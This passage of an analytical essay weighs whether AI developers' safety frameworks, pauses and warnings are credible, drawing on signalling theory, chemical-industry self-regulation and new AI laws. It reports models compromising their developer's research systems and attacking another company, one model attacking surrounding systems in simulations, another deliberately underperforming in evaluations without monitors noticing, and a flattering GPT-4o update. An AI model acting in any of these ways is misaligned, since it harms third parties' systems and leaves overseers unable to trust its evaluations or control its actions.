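| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July break-in |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August, with many tasks still on hold on 18 August |
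| Astra's release | Until 3 September; the original date is unclear |
| Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | Limited at first to a small group of testers |

OpenAI described the burden as heavy, but its figures suggest that it was manageable. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. In the week after the Astra finding, the computing power it devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But OpenAI shifted about 85% of that computing power to other models, so the total hardly changed, though it lost some time on its best model.

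OpenAI would probably have paused training in July even without a safety framework, because its models had compromised its own research systems and attacked another company. Several critics thought the framework required more. They told Nolan that the models involved already seemed to be Critical, a level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for doubt, because one way to qualify as Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels".

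The August restrictions are better evidence that the framework mattered. OpenAI had already tightened security for all its research, and it imposed extra limits on Astra alone as soon as it judged that the model might have crossed a threshold. Astra's computing power fell sharply within a week. But OpenAI had just suffered a break-in, so it might have been careful with a model that was better at hacking even without the framework. The Trump administration was also working on a process for evaluating models before release, and OpenAI told the administration about the delay. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* suggested that such caution helps the companies appeal to investors before selling shares. In the same article, OpenAI's spokesperson cited the training pause as an example of what companies do for safety.

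OpenAI also interpreted its rule leniently. The framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it had not specified them when it wrote the rule in 2025. In August, OpenAI stopped only the work that didn't meet its new security requirements. It then decided what would count as adequate and had concluded by 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

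Test results supported that conclusion. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that tried to trick it into complying, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers pushed Astra to deliberately underperform in evaluations, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI treated this as a trend to investigate and released the model. The framework thus probably affected the timing of Astra's release and what users could do with the model, but not whether OpenAI released it.

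### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published an assessment of nine companies in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using public documents, research, news reports and a company survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh.

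The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. They called this "moving the goalposts". The finding is consistent with Anthropic's February policy.

The grades deserve less weight. The institute has long called for aggressive action on AI, and its panel included researchers who share its concerns, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. None of the three companies with failing grades answered the survey, so their results may partly reflect how little they disclose. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because customers can then add their own safety controls. Like the earlier scores for the White House pledge, the grades mostly measure what companies promise and publish. Anthropic came first even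 though it had dropped its most demanding promise a few months earlier.

### The features that went with restraint

xAI's limit was the clearest of these rules, yet the company exceeded it within a week. The numerical threshold made the breach easy to see, but xAI apparently expected that being caught would do it little harm.

OpenAI's two cybersecurity cases make a more useful comparison because they involve the same company and framework. In February, OpenAI read an inconvenient requirement narrowly, but in August it restricted Astra before it was sure that the model had crossed the threshold. This may be partly because a Critical rating demands more than a High one, but OpenAI had also just seen its models attack another company. After that, the danger was no longer hypothetical, and lax security threatened OpenAI itself.

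It also helped that OpenAI could obey its rule in part, by moving computing power to other models and restricting Astra's hacking abilities while selling the rest of the product. Anthropic's old rule could have stopped the company altogether, and Anthropic abandoned it. But a rule that is easier to obey may also achieve less, and OpenAI made its rule easier to obey by interpreting "halt" as a partial pause.

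Persuasion lacks most of these advantages. OpenAI's framework has had no persuasion threshold since 2025, and a manipulative chatbot is unlikely to cause a single incident as obvious as a break-in. The harm also falls mainly on users and voters, whereas a model that hacks can damage its developer's own systems. As a partial response, a developer could sell a very persuasive model for coding and research but bar political consultancies and companion apps from using it. This would cost far less than withholding the model from everyone.

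## What makes a safety promise credible

If a developer promised to keep its most persuasive model away from political consultancies, outsiders would learn little from the promise alone, because a company that planned to break it could make it just as easily. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning it is free to make and doesn't bind the speaker. Cheap talk can work well between people who want the same thing, such as two drivers waving each other across a narrow bridge. It works badly when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true, as a company does when it tells customers that its chatbot is safe.

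### Costly signals

Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* how actions can convey information that words can't. In his example, some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others 1, but the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Education costs the better workers half as much, perhaps because they find studying easier.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker would pay 1.5 for the education and keep only 0.5, so he takes the lower wage. A better worker pays 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so she studies. Employers can then tell the two apart, even if the education taught nobody anything useful. If employers asked for only 0.8 units, both kinds of worker would study, and employers could not use a diploma to tell them apart.

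An expensive action reveals a company's priorities only if a company with other priorities would find it too expensive to imitate.

Suppose pausing a release costs a company 20, as in the earlier example of the three-month fix. One company places a value of 25 on avoiding the harm the unfixed model would do. Another cares only about its reputation. The table shows what each gains or loses by pausing.

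| Reputational gain from pausing | Company that cares about the harm | Company that cares only about its reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 + 10 − 20 = 15, so it pauses | 10 − 20 = −10, so it releases |
| 30 | 25 + 30 − 20 = 35, so it pauses | 30 − 20 = 10, so it pauses |

If the reputational gain from pausing is 10, only the company that cares about the harm pauses, so observers can tell which company that is, but if the gain is 30, both companies pause and observers can't tell them apart. A pause distinguishes the two only when R < C < R + H, where C is the cost of pausing, R is the reputational gain, and H is the value the caring company puts on avoiding the harm.

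A share sale could plausibly raise the gain that much. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that Anthropic's planned sale could value the company at about $1.4 trillion. If a change in investors' opinion moved that valuation by 1%, it would be worth $14 billion. But investors may also prefer a company that releases quickly, in which case a pause before a share sale would be a stronger signal than usual.

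A pause can also cost less than it appears to. In September 2026, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position can use the chips freed by a training pause to serve paying customers. If serving them earned the company 12, the pause would cost only 8, and a reputational gain of 10 would justify it.

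A company that sincerely cares about safety would pause a release even if it had never promised to, so a pause made only to keep a promise is poor evidence that the company cares.

### Tying one's own hands

A company can also make a promise credible by agreeing to a penalty for breaking it. Suppose it signs a contract with a large customer and agrees to pay 15 if it releases the model without the fix. With a reputational gain of 10, the company that cares only about its reputation would lose 10 by pausing and 15 by releasing, so it would pause. It would therefore rather not sign, unless signing brought it more than 10 in good publicity. The caring company intends to pause anyway, so it loses nothing by signing. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a company from the contract before it has to decide on any release.

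A safety commitment constrains a developer only if it is hard to reverse. A safety framework that the developer can rewrite on its own is therefore a weaker constraint than a customer contract, which the developer can't change without the customer's agreement.

In 2023, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The paper distinguishes tying hands from three other ways to make a signal costly. A sender can incur a cost at the start that it cannot recover, for example by building a large testing facility. It can commit to continuing costs, for example by submitting to ongoing verification. Or it can incur an upfront cost that it may later recover, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret. The paper also warns that companies may think about such costs differently from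 governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

### The dispute over *Decoding Intentions*

In one of the paper's case studies, on the release of language models, Anthropic had decided not to release its chatbot Claude and changed its mind only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper praised the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

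How strongly the delay signals Anthropic's priorities depends on how much Anthropic expected to give up. ChatGPT's success suggests that it gave up a great deal, but few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular so quickly, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less.

The paper caused a dispute at OpenAI because Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, was on the company's board. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that Altman reprimanded her in an email and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. He then allegedly tried to have her removed. According to The Decoder, which drew on a New Yorker article, board members compared accounts and concluded that Altman had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and considered the discussions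 normal boardroom debate.

The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days and Toner left the board. Toner denied that the board had acted to slow OpenAI down for the sake of safety (Fortune, 2023), though people sometimes cite the episode as an attempt to do so. The quarrel is better evidence of how much Altman cared about OpenAI's reputation for safety, at least while a regulator was paying attention.

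### Washing and hypocrisy

Critics have several names for promises made for show. Greenwashing means making a product or company look better for the environment than it is. A paint maker might advertise its recyclable tins while its factory pollutes a river. Ethics washing means using signs of ethical care, such as principles or advisory boards, to look responsible or to head off regulation. An AI company does this if it appoints a board of philosophers but never lets them see a product before launch. Safetywashing means presenting work as reducing AI risk when it does little to reduce it. For example, a company might train a model to follow instructions better because customers want that, then present the result as a safety breakthrough.

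Hypocrisy is a failure to live up to a standard that one professes. None of the three kinds of washing requires it:

- The paint maker may never have told anyone that polluting rivers is wrong. It misleads customers about its effect on the environment, and can do so using only true statements about tins.
- The AI company may follow its published principles to the letter because they ask so little. The board misleads people about how the company makes decisions.
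- The researchers behind the supposed breakthrough may sincerely believe that it reduces risk. The public still gets a false idea of how much safer the model is.

Hypocrisy can also occur without washing. An executive who says everyone should slow down, and openly admits that his own company won't, is arguably a hypocrite, but he misleads nobody. Outsiders who want to detect washing should therefore look at what the safety work achieves, whereas a charge of hypocrisy requires only comparing words with conduct.

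### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In late September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The American chemical industry launched a large self-regulation programme in 1989, and researchers had unusually good data to evaluate it.

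The chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in response to a collapse in its reputation. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The public mostly didn't distinguish between companies, so one company's failures also hurt companies that had been careful.

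The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not results. For example, they required continuing reductions in waste without specifying how large, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a company for falling short.

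*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members using a government register of toxic emissions. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The study weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. After joining, members didn't improve faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them better. Members may also have looked dirtier partly because they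 reported their emissions more carefully.

Total emissions across the industry nevertheless fell by almost half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace, possibly because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to companies outside the programme. If so, membership worked as a "smoke screen", King and Lenox's term for a standard that makes good and bad companies look alike.

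King and Lenox contrasted this with the nuclear power industry, where self-regulation seems to have worked much better. A government regulator backed the industry's own inspection body, which twice shared its assessments with the regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The chemical industry later added outside verification and a system for disciplining members. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, saw signs that this helped. Later studies were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* used data from 821 plants and found no discernible average effect on emissions after certification became mandatory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents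 either. Checking that a plant has the right procedures may reveal little about its emissions.

AI safety frameworks resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in that they mostly prescribe procedures, and companies judge their own compliance. AI has some advantages over the chemical industry, since there are only a few leading developers, as in nuclear power, and the public can tell Anthropic from xAI more easily than it could tell one chemical company from another. But King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care had failed only because the law already required facilities to report their emissions. No comparable register exists for manipulation by chatbots.

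### Laws that penalise a broken promise

Legislation can supply the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. Three sets of rules now do this for the largest AI developers.

| Rules | What they enforce | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on new models, and incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
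| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, registration with the state, and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assessment and reduction of severe risks, including manipulation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; power to fine scheduled from August 2026 |

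Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a company for breaching its safety duties, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The state does not appear to have penalised anyone under the law so far. SB 53 does not require outside audits, unlike an earlier bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both, that the governor vetoed. Wiener predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Trump's order seeks a uniform national policy and threatens state laws like SB 53.

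New York has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The attorney general can sue companies that make false statements or fail to file required reports, according to the governor's announcement, EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. A company that honestly publishes a weak framework therefore faces little risk of being sued on either ground.

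The EU code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. A developer that refuses to sign must comply with the act by other means.

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At last quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's limit is much higher, at 3% of annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion at that rate. Even a small fine could be expensive if it came with a public finding that the company had lied about safety, but most of the punishment would then come from customers and investors.

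Neither state law does much about persuasion. Under the RAISE Act, a chatbot that misled millions of voters wouldn't qualify as a catastrophic risk, because a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or unsupervised conduct such as a cyberattack.

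Newer laws on chatbots and children come closer to constraining persuasive systems. They regulate what a product does, so a company can't avoid them by writing a safety framework that promises little. From June 2027, a New York law will restrict emotionally manipulative or sycophantic responses to minors, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California will require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

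### Why some companies keep two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a detailed voluntary safety policy and a separate document written for regulators. OpenAI says its legal document is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go further. It gives a reasonable technical justification for having both, which is that the laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power and define catastrophe in particular ways, and OpenAI wants to be able to use other definitions as the science develops.

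A law that makes companies follow their own safety promises can also lead them to promise less, at least in legally binding documents. A company that promises regulators twelve tests and runs eleven may have broken the law, but if it had promised only three, it would have exceeded its obligations. A careful lawyer would therefore advise promising three, even if the company sincerely intended to run all twelve.

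The effect on safety depends on what companies would otherwise publish. If a company had to put everything into one binding document, it might stop publishing its more experimental plans, and outsiders would know less. But a detailed voluntary policy can make people think the law enforces much more than it does. The legal document also isn't less detailed on every topic, as OpenAI's coverage of manipulation shows.

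Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027, but an auditor can only check a company against the standards that apply to it. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its legal document because the document requires so little. She proposes that an independent body of experts write the standards and a government regulator oversee that body, as is done for company accounts. She also reports the opposing view of the policy analyst Dean Ball that SB 53's looseness is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to specify the best methods. Her proposal would partly address his concern, since the experts could update their standards without new legislation.

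### The November 2026 lawsuit

Voluntary statements can also have legal consequences under older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that when the state later asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a spokesperson replied that the company had already paused training its most capable models. A pause can apparently help a company in court as well as in the press.

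On 12 November, four non-profits, including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. They rely on a California law against unfair business practices, and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computer systems. The claim concerns cyberattacks and loss of control far more than persuasion.

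The plaintiffs use the companies' own warnings as evidence. The complaint cites Elon Musk's remark in 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* pairs this with an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly". Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites a statement Anthropic filed with the US financial regulator two days earlier, which said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

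The court has not ordered the companies to stop anything, and the request is so sweeping that it seems unlikely to succeed in full. But the suit has already made it riskier for chief executives to warn of catastrophe, because future plaintiffs can quote them. Executives who keep warning will be somewhat more believable, but others may say less, including those who are sincerely worried.

### Reputation as a constraint

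Showing that a company made a safety promise to protect its reputation doesn't show that the promise is empty. Concern for its reputation may even explain why the company keeps the promise. A developer that delays a manipulative chatbot purely to avoid a scandal has still delayed it. Similarly, if a restaurant owner keeps her kitchen clean only because she fears a bad review, her customers are no more likely to fall ill than if she loved hygiene for its own sake.

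Spence's theory supports this. He wrote about job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty and so must rely on costly signals. He noted that more prominent participants can rely on a reputation for reliable signalling instead. AI developers release models several times a year, so people can compare this year's promises with last year's conduct. When OpenAI disclosed its training pause in August 2026, Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. He may have been trying to present a pause forced on him by a security breach in a good light. But because he described it as keeping a promise, he would find it harder to ignore a similar situation next time.

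Reputation constrains a company only where outsiders can see what it does. A restaurant owner who fears bad reviews might keep the dining room clean and neglect the storeroom. Developers have a strong reason to train their chatbots to refuse to write propaganda for terrorists, because anyone can ask for it and publish the result. Reputation does less to stop a chatbot from gradually making a lonely user more dependent on it, since hardly anyone outside the company can see that happening.

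## The argument that the warnings are insincere

Some critics of AI developers argue that the companies don't believe their own warnings. Applied to manipulation, the argument runs:

1. AI companies call manipulation by AI a grave risk.
2. They release persuasive systems without the restraint that such a risk would call for.
3. Anyone who believed the warning would hold back.
4. The companies therefore don't believe the warning, and give it for some other reason.

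Most people who make this argument mean warnings about extinction or loss of control, which the companies now give much more often than warnings about manipulation. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called it "intellectually dishonest" of Dario Amodei to warn about advanced AI while building it, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. LeCun worked for a rival. He also considers today's language models a dead end, so he disputes the danger as well as Amodei's good faith.

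### What else the warnings might be for

Some critics suspect that the warnings are advertising. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated sales claims and presents them as dangers. He was writing mostly about academics and journalists, but the idea also applies to companies, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also promoting it as powerful. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and of utopia both exaggerate what the systems can do.

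The suspicion that these warnings are advertising fits persuasion better than it fits bioweapons. No lawful customer wants help making a bioweapon, but advertisers and campaigns would pay for a model that changes minds. However, a reputation for manipulation would frighten ordinary users, and OpenAI promises them that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Experiments have also found the models more persuasive than elite debaters, so Altman's 2023 warning turned out to be largely true, even if he meant it as advertising.

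Others think the companies want to shape regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he meant using fear to get rules that suited it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he later compared an oversight body backed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to the office where Americans queue for driving licences. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei described "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" as part of the company's basic principle. A better answer to Sacks is that Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which puts its main duties on large developers and so does little to protect them from start-ups.

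The timing of the warnings looks bad for the companies. American developers began asking for a slowdown when Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were undercutting them on price. Kristy Loke of King's College London called this "very suspicious timing" in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Tom's Hardware), although she thinks the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute also thinks many of the concerns are genuine, but fears the companies will form a "safety cartel".

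Anthropic also faces the opposite complaint, that it wants too little regulation. In autumn 2026, someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted for a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that any override should be narrow and should come with a stronger national standard. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* answered that the draft's standard was not strong. The bill suggests self-interest, but not quite the kind that Sacks alleges, because overriding state laws would relieve Anthropic's competitors too.

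Other critics see the warnings as a distraction from present harms. When AI leaders signed a statement about extinction in 2023, Bender wrote that people should worry about what companies were already doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", as quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes while neglecting everyday chatbot errors, and has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the extinction statement, argued in Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments and companies had to deal with misinformation and future risks together.

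The theory that companies issue warnings to distract people from present harms fits poorly with the argument about manipulation. Manipulation by chatbots is a present harm, so a company with that aim would say little about it. OpenAI has said less about it since 2023, which makes the distraction theory more plausible but weakens the premise that companies call manipulation a grave risk.

### What the Associated Press found

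In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the leading models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent pre-release testing. The Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, asked what the companies stood to gain from saying so. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and the midterm elections were approaching.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the companies wanted to look like the safest bet to investors and to the chipmakers and cloud companies that supply their computing power. That would leave less for smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction drew attention away from uses of AI that already kill people, such as military ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, believes the danger is real, but said the companies'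 talk dissipated the political will to address it.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to that company's recent pause in training. Anthropic's reply addresses the share sale, which can't explain calls for regulation made years earlier, but not the suspicion that the company has wanted to keep out competitors all along.

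These gains do not prove that the warnings are insincere, because a company that believed its warnings would gain just as much. Dentists profit from recommending check-ups, which are still good for people's teeth. Developers also see new models first, which gives them an innocent reason to be the ones giving the warnings. Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, told Business Standard that developers are often best placed to understand how their models might fail, though he saw a tension in letting them certify their own products.

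The most telling evidence in the report is what the companies asked for. Conrad Stosz, who once led the US government's centre for testing AI models, observed that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that centre and instead vowed to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluator that could profit from private audits, so his complaint runs somewhat against his employer's interest. But Amodei had argued in June that the government should have the power to block releases, which is hard to reconcile with wanting only friendly auditors.

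### Whether the warnings cover today's chatbots

A company can sincerely warn about future systems or misuse and still release a product. Altman's post about superhuman persuasion was a prediction, and Amodei has tied his most serious concerns to a future "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Other warnings are about misuse. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because of what other people might do with it, and its 2026 manipulation category covers influence operations and election interference.

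This defence has a problem, because a warning about the next model never requires the developer to do anything about the current one. Altman's prediction has roughly come true for text conversations, yet OpenAI hasn't said that its warning applies to its current products. It could answer that most of the effect on opinions fades within months, so the models aren't superhuman in the way that matters. But it would then need to specify what result would count as superhuman, and it abandoned its scale for persuasion in 2025.

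Some dangers arise without misuse. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, made the model flatter people, and no malicious customer was involved. When customers do misuse a model, they have often bought it from the developer.

### Safeguards as a form of restraint

A developer can take a risk seriously without withholding a model. In October 2026, Amodei replied to criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, by listing steps that he said had cost Anthropic money. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which reproduces the reply, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are strict enough to obstruct ordinary biologists, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic also had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June. Amodei thinks the company gave up much of a several-month lead.

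Calvin's list included Anthropic's $500 billion in deals for computing power, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its dropped commitment to pause. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility, but accepted that Anthropic had handled some other matters badly. He also acknowledged that people could find ulterior motives for each of his own examples. Still, the delay and the biology filters make it hard to conclude that Anthropic doesn't believe its warnings about hacking and bioweapons.

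But none of the main examples on Amodei's list concerns persuasion. To address persuasion, developers rely on usage policies, monitoring and training models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models now refuse nearly all requests to persuade people of clearly harmful things, but will argue for almost any ordinary political position. This seems about right if manipulation is a moderate risk, but not if it is comparable to bioweapons, which Altman listed it alongside in 2023.

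A company can avoid the charge of insincerity by admitting that it changed its mind. OpenAI didn't do that when it removed persuasion from its framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it had come to see persuasion as less dangerous.

### Why a believer might release anyway

The argument's weakest premise is that anyone who believed the warning would hold back. A sincere developer might think that if it withdrew its chatbot, people would use a more harmful one. Suppose the chatbot does 100 units of harm a year. If 90% of its users would switch to a rival's chatbot that does 20% more harm per user, withdrawing it would raise the total to 108. Withdrawal reduces harm only when s × r < 1, where s is the share of users who would switch and r is the rival's harm per user divided by the developer's.

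Amodei adds that a careful company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry, which he calls a "race to the top". Most of Anthropic's large rivals have published safety frameworks since it published its own in 2023, which partly supports his claim. However, the largest developers, including Anthropic, have since weakened their commitments to pause, so companies can evidently also follow one another in lowering standards.

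The strongest reply to the rival defence is that every developer can use it at once, so each release gives the next company an excuse. The developer also makes its own estimates of s, the share of users who would switch to a rival, and r, the harm of the rival's product relative to its own, and it profits from high estimates. For a companion chatbot, s may be low, since many people who lost GPT-4o wanted that model back and some tried to rebuild it. If only half the users would switch, the rival's product would have to be more than twice as harmful for withdrawal to do more harm than good.

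A developer that feels trapped by competition should also want rules that bind everyone. Anthropic called for a global pause in June, and OpenAI's representatives told reporters that they had discussed pausing with Anthropic and Google. But Calvin found that Anthropic's leaked bill set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model, which is evidence against Anthropic wanting such rules.

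A second defence is that releasing models gradually lets society and the developer learn while the stakes are low, as Altman told the Senate in 2023. Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows how well this can work. The model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to Zvi's *AI #163*, and Anthropic offered it first to cybersecurity companies so that they could fix the software before attackers had anything similar.

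But people are harder to correct than software. The debating experiments suggest that people rarely notice a persuader's false claims, so just talking to chatbots may teach them little. OpenAI did learn from the flattering GPT-4o update, but only after releasing it to all its users. Gradual release also requires time between steps. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as they had been a year earlier.

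Finally, a developer may believe that its product is dangerous but that its benefits outweigh the risks. Surgeons use anaesthetics every day knowing that they can kill. Persuasive chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories and raised money for charity.

But a surgeon's patient agrees to the risk and gets the benefit, whereas a developer collects the revenue while users and voters bear much of the risk. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport takes the companies' warnings at face value and accuses them of disregarding public safety by building what they themselves describe as weapons. This is a serious objection, but it is an accusation of recklessness, which only works if the companies believe what they say. It is also weaker when applied to the risks of persuasion than to the risk of extinction, because the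 possible harm is smaller and the benefits are easier to see.

Critics can still reasonably argue that a company that releases a product is less likely to believe its own warnings. But the release does not prove that the company is insincere. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a company with the same rivals would be to release the product if it did believe the warnings.

### Who would have to be sincere

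Calling a company sincere can mean that its chief executive believes the warnings, that its staff believe them, or that the belief influences what the company releases. A company can be sincere in one of these senses but not the others. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, saying that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt", and his resignation makes that denial easier to believe.

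At least some people inside these companies believe the warnings, but their belief may have little effect if the company rewards growth. Hitzig makes a similar argument about advertising. The critical post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find models safe describes a similar process from the inside.

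A company can release a model despite internal warnings without anyone being insincere. A researcher writes an honest warning, a product manager sees that users love the new model, and an executive sides with the product manager because the researcher can't quantify the concern. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 went roughly like that. It would be wrong to infer from such a launch that the researcher was pretending, because the executive made the decision. The executive may not have been pretending either, and may have shared the worry but thought it too vague to act on.

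The argument therefore supports the claim that a belief had little effect on a decision much better than the claim that nobody held it. Critics who want to change what companies release could drop the second claim without weakening their case much.

### The November 2026 statement

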